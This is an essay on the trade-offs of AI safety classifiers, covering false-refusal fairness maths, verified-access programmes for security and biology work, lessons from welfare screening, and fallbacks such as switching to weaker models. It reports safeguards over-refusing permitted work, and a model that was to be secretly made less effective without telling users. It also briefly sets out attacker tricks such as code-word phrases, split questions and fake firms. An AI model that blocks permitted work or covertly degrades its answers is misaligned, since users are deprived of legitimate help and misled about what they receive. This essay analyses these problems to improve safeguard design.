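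Alexandra Chouldechova set out the constraint in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a study of scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Applied to one group's requests to an AI model, it is

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Here *p* is the group's base rate, and the false positive rate (FPR) is its false refusal rate. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of its harmful requests that the classifier misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its blocked requests that are harmful.

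The identity follows from counting. If a group sends *N* requests, of which *pN* are harmful, the classifier catches (1 − FNR)*pN* of the harmful ones. For each one it catches, it also blocks (1 − PPV)/PPV harmless requests. Multiplying the two gives the number of false refusals, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* harmless requests gives the FPR.

Suppose security testers and schoolteachers each send 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 of the testers' and 100 of the teachers' are harmful. In both groups, the classifier misses 10% of harmful requests, and half of the requests it blocks are harmful. It catches 900 harmful requests from testers and blocks 900 harmless ones, a false refusal rate of 0.91%. It catches 90 harmful requests from teachers and blocks 90 harmless ones, a rate of 0.09%. A harmless request is therefore about ten times as likely to be refused if it comes from a tester. The company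 can equalise any two of the miss rate, the false refusal rate and the share of blocked requests that are harmful, but the third will then differ between the groups.

| Equal in both groups | What differs | Testers | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed harms (10%), harmful share of blocks (50%) | False refusal rate | 0.91% | 0.09% |
| Missed harms (10%), false refusal rate (0.09%) | Harmful share of blocks | 91% | 50% |
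| False refusal rate (0.09%), harmful share of blocks (50%) | Missed harms | 91% | 10% |

Groups with different base rates can share all three measures only if the classifier never blocks a harmless request or never catches a harmful one. A perfect classifier would meet the first condition, but no safety classifier is close to perfect.

In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) point out that a single threshold generally gives groups different PPVs, even if each score is the true probability of harm. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, the testers' blocked requests might mostly score 0.9 and the teachers' 0.6. A block would then be right about 90% of the time for testers and 60% for teachers. They describe an algorithm that equalises, across groups, the share of harmful requests among those blocked and the share among those allowed. It needs a separate rule for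 each group and sometimes a random draw, so two people in the same group with the same score could get different answers.

For a safety classifier, PPV is the least important of the three measures to equalize across groups. An honest user cares about the chance of a refusal, which is the FPR, and a potential victim cares about the FNR. PPV mainly helps the staff who decide whether a block is worth investigating, and they can allow for a difference between groups. But giving up equal PPV does not guarantee that a classifier can equalize the FPR and FNR across groups. The table's second row requires a classifier that is much better than the original at telling testers' harmless requests from harmful ones, and changing the threshold cannot achieve that.

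### When separate thresholds are justified

If scores are true probabilities and each type of error is equally bad in every group, a single threshold minimizes total loss. A company therefore needs a reason to use separate thresholds.

One good reason to use separate thresholds is that the same score means different things in different groups. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts in languages such as Swahili can score lower than those in English. A lower threshold for Swahili would correct this measurement error without assuming that Swahili speakers are more dangerous. It would probably also increase their false refusals, so a classifier that works equally well in both languages would be better.

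A threshold based on a group's base rate is much harder to defend. Suppose a company found that 2 in 100,000 requests from one ethnic group were harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 from everyone else, and that a certain wording was 60 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. A request with that wording would have about a 0.12% chance of being harmful if it came from a member of that group, and 0.06% if it came from anyone else. If the break-even point were 0.1%, the company would refuse the request from a member of the group and answer the same request from anyone else.

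The argument for setting different thresholds by ethnicity is that ignoring a real difference in base rates leaves some victims unprotected. But people would be refused because of what strangers in their group had done, and they could not leave the group. The company would have to infer ethnicity from names or ways of writing, and its estimate of the base rate would partly reflect whom it had chosen to investigate. Attackers could also imitate the group with the looser threshold. Using language as a sign of danger has the same weakness, because anyone with a translation tool can switch languages.

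Profession and purpose are better grounds for separate thresholds because they relate to what makes a request legitimate, such as the system owner's permission for a penetration test. A professional tester also loses more from a refusal, which raises the break-even threshold. Companies can also verify a user's profession instead of relying on a typed claim that anyone could make.

Even so, a rule based on profession can favour some nationalities over others, because passports, company registrations and recognised certificates are easier to get in some countries than in others. A company that verifies its users should compare approval rates by country and language, just as it compares false refusal rates.

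### What verification changes

Verification gives the company better information: if verified professionals are less likely to be attackers, the same suspicious wording implies a smaller chance of harm when it comes from them. The company can then loosen their threshold on the classifier's score while keeping the same break-even probability, so it doesn't have to care less about harm from professionals.

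Suppose 10,000 people want help writing exploits, and 100 of them are attackers. All of them apply for verified access, and the check approves 80% of legitimate applicants and 2% of attackers. The approved group contains 7,920 legitimate people and 2 attackers, so the share of attackers falls from 1% to about 0.025%. If everyone sends the same number of requests and the break-even share of attackers is 0.1%, the company should answer verified people and block the rest.

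The result depends heavily on how many attackers pass the check. If half of them did, attackers would make up 0.63% of the approved group, and the company should block that group too. Approving all 9,900 legitimate people would only lower that share to 0.5%.

The check also leaves the legitimate people it turns down worse off. In the first version of the example, 1,980 of them remain unverified alongside 98 attackers, who now make up 4.7% of that group instead of 1%. Under the formula, the same requests from these legitimate people now count as nearly five times as suspicious. A company that tightens its public threshold after launching verified access should therefore count the effect on them as a drawback.

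Verification also deters misuse, because approved users have given the company their names and can lose access. This works only if the company can detect misuse, so companies running these programmes usually keep records of what people ask.

### Who can get verified access

In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a trial of verified access for security work. The programme is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak. Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program in April and divided it into three tiers in October. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Both companies also have programmes for biology.

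| Programme | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cyber, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Users of the free plan |
| Anthropic cyber, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Individuals |
| Anthropic cyber, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Individuals and most infrastructure operators |
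| Anthropic life sciences | Life-science researchers in vetted organisations | Mythos models for biology research | Biologists outside those organisations |
| OpenAI cyber, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations, governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | People under 18 |
| OpenAI cyber, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and some specialised cyber models | Individuals, with a few exceptions |
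| OpenAI biology research | Organisations | General models for biology, including clinical and public-health work | Individuals |
| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with a business agreement, US university labs | Models built for life-science research | Individuals, and foreign university labs without an agreement |

#### Security work

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individuals to provide a government photo ID and describe the work, and they may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations must provide their legal name, address and registration number. Defense Access also requires basic account security, such as a second login step. Organisations that connect their own software must also replace their access keys every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the second login step must resist phishing, and long-lived keys are no longer allowed.

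Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission, and applicants must show evidence of past work. An established testing firm can show, for example, a recognised accreditation or public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two or more testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. The firm must also run background checks. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government.

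Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems and independent vulnerability research. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a separate approval. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. The looser rules apply only to cybersecurity, so a verified hospital security team is still subject to the ordinary biology classifier.

In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave a target of seven business days for a decision. The company has since changed the target to two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, although high demand is delaying the Red Team reviews. Participants must let Anthropic retain their data, though some organisations are exempt. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a default retention period of 30 days for the company's Mythos models.

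Some grounds for rejection have little to do with the applicant's honesty. Anthropic considers the laws of the country where an organisation operates and the risks that someone could divert the model's abilities or that a government could compel access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable concerns about where dangerous help might end up, but an honest applicant can do nothing about most of them. In July, Anthropic wrote that it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake.

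The two companies differ most in what they offer individuals. Anthropic gives them only its lowest tier, but this tier includes its most capable models. At OpenAI, an individual approved for Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but faces the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 models. An independent defender using OpenAI's models therefore has to use an older model or accept a stricter threshold, while an approved company can avoid both.

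OpenAI also judges applicants partly by their ability to strengthen security for others. This makes sense if it can review only a limited number of applicants, since the maintainer of a widely used program protects many users. But it favours well-known applicants over an administrator who looks after one clinic. Neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees approval.

#### Biology

Anthropic's life-science programme started later and has been much narrower. In August 2026, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. To qualify, the head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution had to complete a verification form. Verification did not change the threshold on Fable models, which still blocked professional biology for these scientists, so they had to use the weaker Opus models.

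At the same time, the company enrolled the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, a separate programme developed with the US government. In September, R&D World described it as invitation-only and limited to selected American organisations, but Anthropic now takes applications. Successful applicants get Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2 but with fewer restrictions, so verification changes only what the safeguards block.

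On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. The average difference is small, but the effect on virologists would be large if the blocked tasks were the ones that make up their job.

OpenAI's early biology programme was open only to selected institutions that already had a service agreement. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* told interested institutions to request an application from their account representative. Approved users could get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the system still blocked help with weapons.

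The current programme for general models is open to more organisations but has demanding terms. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for proof of identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. An organisation must name someone responsible for insider threats and report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if misuse of its access leads to third-party claims, unless it is a government body that the law forbids from doing so. A four-person laboratory may lack the lawyers and security staff that a large drug company has to handle these terms.

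Organisations need an Enterprise or Business agreement to use GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's models for life-science research, though American university laboratories have a separate route. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday work such as planning experiments and a Research tier for the most advanced work. Discovery users face stricter monitoring and need a further review to move to the Research tier. Like the cyber tiers, these tiers give a company more than two choices, so it can loosen the threshold for routine biology without also opening access to the most dangerous subjects.

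### Whether effort screens out the right people

Forms, waiting and identity checks are a burden even for people who pass. A company might hope that this burden is useful because only serious professionals will accept it.

Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser made the classic case for such burdens in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). A government often cannot tell who needs help most, but it can make people reveal this by making the benefit burdensome to get. Suppose a $100 benefit requires five hours in a queue. Someone who could earn $10 an hour gives up $50 and applies, while someone who could earn $40 an hour would give up $200 and doesn't apply. The queue wastes time, but the government can spend the money it saves on those who still apply.

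This works only if the burden deters the people it is meant to screen out more than the people it is meant to let through. A queue may deter high earners more because their time is worth more. A complicated form may have the opposite effect, since a well-educated applicant can complete it in an hour while someone who reads poorly may give up.

#### Closing disability offices

Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li tested the effect of a heavier burden on applicants in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019). The US Social Security Administration runs local offices that help people apply for disability benefits, and it closed more than a hundred of them after 2000. The researchers compared areas whose nearest office had closed with similar areas whose nearest office closed later.

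After a closure, disability applications in the surrounding area fell by 10%, and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. If 100 people had applied before and half had succeeded, 90 would now apply and 42 would succeed, a loss of 10 applicants and 8 recipients. Either the people who gave up were unusually likely to qualify, or some who still applied made a weaker case without help. Either way, the extra burden made the programme worse at reaching people who met its standards.

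The largest losses were among people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions. Crowding at the remaining offices seems to have mattered more than longer journeys. Verified-access programmes risk a similar problem, because a backlog of applications burdens applicants but is not designed to distinguish honest ones from dishonest ones.

#### Helping older people apply for food assistance

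Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied a lighter burden in *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019). Their experiment covered about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for SNAP, the American food assistance programme, but had not enrolled. They randomly assigned these people to three groups. They told one group that they were likely to qualify, told another the same and offered to help them apply, and gave the control group neither the information nor the offer.

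Within nine months, 6% of the control group had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received information and 18% of those who were also offered help. Information alone therefore led to about 500 more enrolments per 10,000 people, and information with help led to about 1,200 more. Much of the obstacle was that people didn't know about the benefit, and no theory of useful burdens would justify keeping that obstacle.

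The people who enrolled because of the intervention had higher net incomes and were less sick than those who enrolled in the control group. This fits Nichols and Zeckhauser's prediction, since the original burden had put off less needy people more than needier people. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo conclude that this poorer targeting reduced the benefit of the outreach. But the people it brought in were eligible, and tripling enrolment may be worthwhile even if the average new recipient is somewhat better off.

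#### Why the results differ

The two studies reached opposite results but do not contradict each other, because they measured different things. Deshpande and Li measured whether applicants met the disability standard, whereas Finkelstein and Notowidigdo compared need among people who were nearly all likely to be eligible. The people and burdens also differed, since losing an office takes help away from people who were relying on it, while a letter or telephone call reaches people who had not applied. The results therefore don't establish whether burdens improve targeting in general, so a company has to find out who gives up at each step of its own application.

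An experiment in Indonesia suggests that the most useful part of a burden is likely to be a test that ineligible people expect to fail. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) compared automatic enrolment in a cash programme, based on an asset test, with requiring households to apply and then pass the same test. Recipients were substantially poorer when households had to apply, but making the application more burdensome did not improve targeting further. According to the researchers' model, most of the gain came from better-off people not applying because they expected to fail the test.

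The same could happen with verified access. An attacker who expects the company to detect a false identity may stay away, but a longer form does little more to deter him and takes more of every honest applicant's time. The best design would then be a short application followed by a check that is hard to cheat.

### Three applicants

An independent security researcher, a hospital in a poor country and a well-funded attacker differ in how much they would gain from access and in how easily they could pass the check.

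#### The independent researcher

Verification can be quick and take little effort for an individual with a passport and a paid account. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic the same afternoon. This happened before Anthropic introduced tiers, and we can't tell from one case how long people usually wait.

Other legitimate users object to the conditions themselves. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in their own product. Claude Code found one, but the safeguards then blocked work on a fix. The engineer objected to the wait, the demand for identity documents and the loss of data retention exemptions, and used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to confirm and fix the weakness.

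This burden screened out someone with a legitimate purpose and a good enough alternative. The engineer also complained that criminals need no approval, which is true for tasks that open models do well. But Anthropic says people can patch known flaws without verification, so a more accurate classifier would have been the better remedy here.

Verification also doesn't cover all of an independent researcher's work. Anthropic's Defense Access lets an individual confirm that a vulnerability is real but not develop offensive tools. A self-employed penetration tester would have to apply as a firm. Without an accreditation or a public credit in the firm's name, even a highly skilled tester would need a second certified colleague. Letting a known client or professional body vouch for one person would test the same thing without requiring a larger business.

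#### The hospital in a poor country

A hospital with one overworked computer technician may gain more from an AI model's help than a bank with a large security team, but it may also find applying much harder. The hospital can apply for Defense Access, but it has to establish its legal identity, introduce secure logins and manage short-lived keys. Anthropic may also count its country's legal environment against it. These requirements do the reverse of what Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended, because the applicant that most needs access is the least able to meet them.

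The security requirements discourage applicants, but they also make it harder for a criminal to steal the hospital's account and use its looser threshold. Waiving them could therefore expose other people to attack, even if the hospital is honest.

Helping the hospital meet the requirements would be better. In Pennsylvania, information and practical help tripled enrolment without changing who was eligible. A company could offer the same kind of help, or a health ministry could run the secure accounts for several hospitals. Anthropic already lets approved security firms use Claude on behalf of customers who never use the model directly. A hospital that could not pass the check could hire one of these firms, if it could afford to.

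For medical questions, the hospital would have to apply separately to OpenAI's biology programme, which permits clinical and public-health work but does not accept individual doctors. The hospital would also have to appoint someone to oversee insider threats and accept the financial liability. These terms may be reasonable for a laboratory that works with dangerous pathogens, but they are excessive for a clinic that wants to ask how to treat a poisoned child. Ordinary clinical questions should therefore not require verification.

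#### The well-funded attacker

A well-funded attacker can treat the application as a business expense. A criminal group could register a company, wait a year, hire two certified testers and produce a plausible contract. A state could use a real research institute. Either could also steal or buy an approved account. If preparing a false identity cost $100,000 and the group expected to extort $5 million with the model's help, several extra hours of paperwork would not deter it.

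Paperwork is more likely to stop casual attackers, who do not want to show a passport and cannot easily get a false one. That may be very useful if there are many of them. But a check based mainly on effort would also stop poorly resourced defenders, and it would admit well-funded attackers as well as well-funded defenders.

Checks that rely on independent evidence work better against determined attackers. Anthropic prefers public registries and certificates that it can confirm with the issuer, and says a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. Limiting the number of users makes a stolen or dishonest account less useful, and monitoring can reveal activity that doesn't match the stated work. These measures don't require honest applicants to fill in a longer form.

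Verified access can open much of biology to legitimate researchers, but the small set of requests that could lead directly to a weapon should stay blocked even for verified users, because a false approval could do too much damage. At the highest of the cost estimates used earlier for biology, the break-even point is about a one-in-a-million chance that a request comes from an attacker. If one in 10,000 verified users were an attacker, a request that attackers and honest researchers were equally likely to send would still carry about 100 times the break-even risk.

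## Deciding what a refused person gets instead

A false refusal does less damage if the person still gets most of what they asked for. In Jharkhand, a family whose fingerprint failed at the ration shop could in theory use a one-time password sent to a mobile phone. But Muralidharan and colleagues report that few families had a reliable phone number correctly linked to their Aadhaar record. The fallback relied on the same identity database as the check, so a family with a faulty record could fail both. Another Indian state, Andhra Pradesh, introduced fingerprint checks with working fallbacks and got much better results.

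### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

Andhra Pradesh began its project in 2006. It issued smartcards to people who earned wages in a public employment programme or drew a pension for the old, widowed or disabled. Most cards stored the holder's fingerprints. To collect a payment, the holder put the card into a device, which picked a finger at random to scan. If the print matched, a local agent handed over the cash and a receipt. If it did not, staff could take a fingerprint on paper, or a trusted local official could vouch for the person.

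*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2014) tested the cards in eight districts with about 19 million rural residents. A lottery assigned 113 sub-districts to get the cards first and 45 others to wait more than two years. In 2012 the researchers surveyed 8,173 households and compared their answers with official payment records.

Leakage fell by about a third (10.8 percentage points) in the employment programme and by about half (2.9 points) in the pension programme. Workers got their wages 10 days sooner and spent 21 fewer minutes collecting each payment. The share of households that got work through the employment programme rose by 7.4 percentage points, from 42%. Officials had been claiming wages in the names of people who had done no work. Once a claim needed the named person's fingerprint, it seems to have become easier to give that person a real job.

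The researchers found no sign that the cards hurt poor or vulnerable people. They ranked households in each group from worst to best on outcomes such as payment delay and money received. At every rank, households in the areas with cards did at least as well as those in the control areas. A few families could still have lost money while others gained more, but the comparison rules out a large group of losers like the one in Jharkhand.

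Fallbacks can also allow fraud that the check would have stopped. After two years, only about half of the payments in the areas with cards went to people who had one. The researchers found that the fall in leakage came entirely from payments to cardholders, so payments to everyone else probably leaked about as much as before. Total leakage still fell by a third. A check can therefore be worthwhile without covering everyone, and the state could keep paying people it had not yet enrolled.

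The fallbacks can't take all the credit, because the two states differed in other ways.

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions in cash | Subsidised grain |
| Main form of leakage | Officials claimed wages for work that nobody had done | Dealers gave real families too little |
| The check | Usually against fingerprints stored on the card | Online, against the Aadhaar record |
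| Who handed over the benefit | Newly hired agents, usually women from the village | The same dealers as before |
| If the check failed | Paper fingerprint or a trusted official | Password sent to a linked phone |

Fingerprint checks suited Andhra Pradesh's main problem, false claims, better than they suited Jharkhand's. The new agents also mattered, because payments came sooner in villages that had switched to them, even for people without cards. To isolate the effect of the fallbacks, researchers would have to introduce the same check with a fallback in some places and without one in others. Muralidharan and colleagues say only that Andhra Pradesh's simple fallbacks appear to have reduced exclusion significantly.

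### Losing the caseworker in Indiana

In 2007 the US state of Indiana hired IBM to run its welfare offices through websites and call centres. This took away a fallback, the local caseworker who could sort out a mistake. Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* describes a zero-tolerance policy for errors, requirements to resubmit all documents, and long waits on the telephone.

Indiana halted the rollout of IBM's system in 2009 because it was performing badly. By then, the system had reached two-thirds of the state's counties. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared those counties with the rest, using records on nearly 3 million recipients. The state had not chosen the counties at random, so the comparison assumes that enrolment would otherwise have followed the same path in both groups. Their numerous checks support this assumption.

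One year after the change, enrolment had fallen by 15% in SNAP food assistance, 24% in TANF, which pays cash to poor families with children, and 4% in Medicaid, which covers medical costs. Four years after the state scrapped the system, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower than elsewhere.

Among new applicants, those the system put off tended to be less needy. Among people already receiving benefits, those who dropped out when they had to prove their eligibility again had lower incomes, less education and more disability. Wu and Meyer suggest that this difference may explain why earlier studies reached different conclusions about whom paperwork screens out, since some covered first applications and others covered renewals.

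A similar gap could appear among AI users. A new user who is blocked can choose another product, but a researcher halfway through a project has files, notes and working habits built around the current one. A company that studies only new users could conclude that its fallback works well while the people who depend most on the model are leaving.

### A second check before any refusal

The least burdensome fallback is one the user never notices. In Anthropic's newer classifiers, for example, a first stage that takes little compute screens exchanges using only the model's internal activity, and a second stage re-examines the suspicious ones before the system refuses anything.

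Suppose a company receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. The first stage flags 98 of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, which is about 50,000. If the company refused every flagged request, the false refusal rate would be 5%. Instead, the second stage checks the flagged requests, blocks 95 of the 98 harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the flagged harmless ones. The result is about 500 false refusals, a rate of 0.05%, and five missed harms.

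The second stage is better partly because it reads the question and the answer together. An answer about "food flavorings" looks innocent without the question, where the attacker defined the phrase as code for dangerous chemicals. Anthropic found that checking both sides cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing power. Running this check only on suspicious exchanges, and using a first detector that needs very little computing power, reduced the whole system's extra computation to about 1%. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability.

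A second stage can correct false refusals but not missed harms, because it never examines a harmful request that the first stage has passed. The first threshold therefore has to be low. A second stage also cannot help a virologist if both stages apply a policy that restricts virology.

When OpenAI introduced the GPT-5.6 models in mid-2026, it explained that Codex, its programming agent, might hold back an answer while an extra automated check ran. The user sees a message that the check can take extra time. The answer then continues, or the user reads "This content can't be shown". If an account has many recent flagged requests, every request may temporarily be checked, including those unrelated to biology or security. If each check took 20 seconds, a security analyst whose 200 daily requests were all checked would lose more than an hour a day.

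### Switching to a weaker model

When a system does block a request, the usual fallback in Anthropic's apps is a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains how this works in Claude Opus 5.5:

1. If a classifier flags the request or anything else the model has read, the app runs the request again on a weaker model in the same conversation.
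2. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
3. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the flagged text is still in the conversation, the same block may happen again.
4. If the weaker model's own safeguards also block the request, the user can edit it and retry.

Users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they choose whether to edit the request or send it to another model.

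The substitute and the bill both depend on which classifier flagged the request.

| Classifier | Example | Which model answers | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Writing exploits, penetration testing | Opus 4.8 | None |
| Biology | Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Opus 5 | Normal price |
| Advanced AI development | Low-level software for certain AI chips | Opus 5 | Normal price |
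| Extraction of reasoning | Asking for the model's hidden reasoning word for word | None | Normal price |

If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text already produced, whatever the category. The customer also pays for the weaker model's answer, though Anthropic gives a credit for the cost of loading the conversation into that model.

Anthropic applies the same billing rules to Fable 5. The model launched at $10 per million input tokens, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. At that price, a biologist who attaches 100,000 tokens of research papers pays $1 for a refusal and pays again for the fallback's answer, while a security analyst who sends the same amount of text pays nothing for the refusal.

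Anthropic says it charges for these refusals to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. But an attacker who sends 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would pay only about $100, so the charge is a weak deterrent unless the attack needs long prompts. Anthropic also says it charges only in the categories where it makes the fewest mistakes. Its help page refers to low false positive rates, whereas its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, refers to low volumes of false positives. A small profession can have few false positives but a high rate of them. And because Anthropic does not count a block as a false positive if it was intended under its policy, a vaccine researcher can pay for a refusal that neither figure includes.

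According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers checked the use of GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest Codex model at the start of 2026, for signs of suspicious security work and rerouted risky traffic to the older GPT-5.2. Notices about the switch appeared first in a test version of the tool, with other versions to follow, but developers could find the name of the responding model in their request logs. Many of these checks applied to whole accounts, so a programmer who triggered one by mistake might have to apply for verified access to get the stronger model back. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

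With GPT-5.6, OpenAI let users choose between waiting for an extra check and retrying on Luna, a faster and weaker model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the safeguards on Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than earlier safeguards and can interfere with harmless work. Some automatic switching remains. In late 2026, OpenAI warned security professionals with verified access that they might see a message about a fallback model and that safeguards might still block, slow or reroute their requests.

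### When nobody has set up a fallback

Many people use an AI model through software that another company built. That software usually reaches the model through an API, a connection between computer programs. Anthropic does not switch API requests to another model unless the developer has asked for it. The API marks a blocked request as a refusal but returns it as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors won't notice it. If the request was blocked before the model produced any output, the response is empty.

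Suppose a hospital sends 2,000 patient records to a model overnight and asks for a summary of each. The classifiers block 40 of them, perhaps because they mention toxins or infections. Those 40 come back marked "succeeded" but with no text, and in the morning 40 doctors open a blank summary. The doctors and their patients didn't choose the model, and nobody has told them a classifier was involved.

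Anthropic offers developers a setting that automatically retries a refused request on a recommended model, but it does not work for overnight batches like this one or carry over to subagents, the helper models that an AI agent starts for parts of a task. If an agent divides a security review among ten subagents and a classifier blocks one, the final report may omit a tenth of the code with no sign of the gap. If the fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert for when the two counts diverge.

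Test results can also depend on which cloud service the tester used. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the setting in UK AISI's testing software that turns on Anthropic's fallbacks has no effect on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, although the software gives a warning.

OpenAI's API restrictions can be harsher on bystanders. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that suspicious activity can lead to an error message and a temporary loss of access to the model. If the customer gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the person responsible, after warnings and a human review. Without those identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation, so one employee's penetration test could cut off colleagues who have never asked a security question.

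### Partial answers and human help

A system could answer the safe part of a refused question well instead of passing the whole question to a weaker model, which may answer it worse. For example, it could tell a nurse who asks about botulinum toxin which symptoms to watch for, how soon they appear and when to call a poison centre, but not the smallest dangerous dose. Withholding the dose would keep it from a poisoner while depriving her of little.

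OpenAI's closest equivalent, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, advises people whose request has failed to try a narrower one that focuses on prevention or repair and leaves out unnecessary detail. This suits experienced defenders who know which details are unnecessary. Beginners may not know, and the advice doesn't help people who need the sensitive detail. It would be easier for users if the system offered the safe part of an answer itself.

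Attackers can also exploit partial answers. They already break a harmful question into innocent-looking pieces and combine the answers, so a company has to check what a series of partial answers reveals as a whole.

Human help worked well in Andhra Pradesh, where an official could recognise a neighbour, but it is much harder to provide for an AI service. A company that handled a billion requests a day and wrongly refused 0.05% of them would have 500,000 false refusals to review each day. At five minutes each, that would take about 5,200 people working eight hours a day. They would have to read private conversations, and most of them could not tell whether a virology question was legitimate.

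A company could reserve its own reviewers for people it repeatedly blocks and refer urgent cases to an outside service. A poison centre, for example, can ask a nurse about her patient and ring the hospital back, which gives it better evidence of her purpose than any classifier has. The referral should appear with the refusal, because a person dealing with an emergency will not search a help page for it.

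### The dispute over silent limits

All these fallbacks depend on people knowing when they are getting one. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its 319-page system card described a safeguard that would operate without users knowing. Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

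*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described this as a silent switch to a less capable model. But according to *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* (mkotlikov), the system card said that Fable 5 would keep answering while Anthropic made it less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt or the model's internal activity. A switch would at least give users the normal work of a known model, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could say how good the deliberately weakened answers were.

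In the system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic explained the restriction by saying it was concerned about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. The company later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it also wanted to protect the American lead in AI chips and the software that runs them, and pointed out that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models.

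Researchers objected to both the secrecy and the restriction. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about the pace of AI progress should stop using its best model for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also says people were angry partly because new abilities were withheld from AI researchers, though it notes that the restriction targeted only part of AI research.

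Anthropic agreed within two days to end the secrecy. It apologised and said that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. It kept the restriction itself, though Willison (2026) would have preferred Anthropic to drop it entirely, as he wrote in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

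Anthropic's defence of its original choice, an invisible safeguard, is worth considering. Attackers can test a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, and Anthropic said this had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. If so, making the safeguard visible may have increased the number of people it wrongly affects.

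But users could not check that claim, because nobody can count false refusals that look like ordinary answers. They also could not protect themselves. A researcher who doesn't know that a weaker model has taken over may spend a week looking for a mistake in her own code, when she could have checked the model's work or gone elsewhere. In medicine, secretly weakening an answer would be indefensible, since a nurse might act on it. A company can keep its thresholds and scores secret as long as it tells users that a safeguard has changed the answer and which broad policy was responsible.

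### How a fallback changes the threshold

The break-even formula can account for the fallback. Let *f* be the share of a legitimate user's value that the fallback preserves, and *r* the share of the harm that remains possible with the fallback. Suppose a student needs 60 minutes to understand a topic without AI, 10 minutes with the strongest model and 20 with the fallback. The strongest model saves 50 minutes and the fallback saves 40, so *f* is 0.8. If a drug designer needs ten days without AI, one with the strongest model and eight with the fallback, the strongest model saves nine days and the fallback saves two, so *f* is about 0.2.

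Blocking a legitimate request now costs (1 − *f*)*F*, and blocking a harmful one prevents (1 − *r*)*M*. The company should therefore block a request if its probability of being harmful, *p*, satisfies

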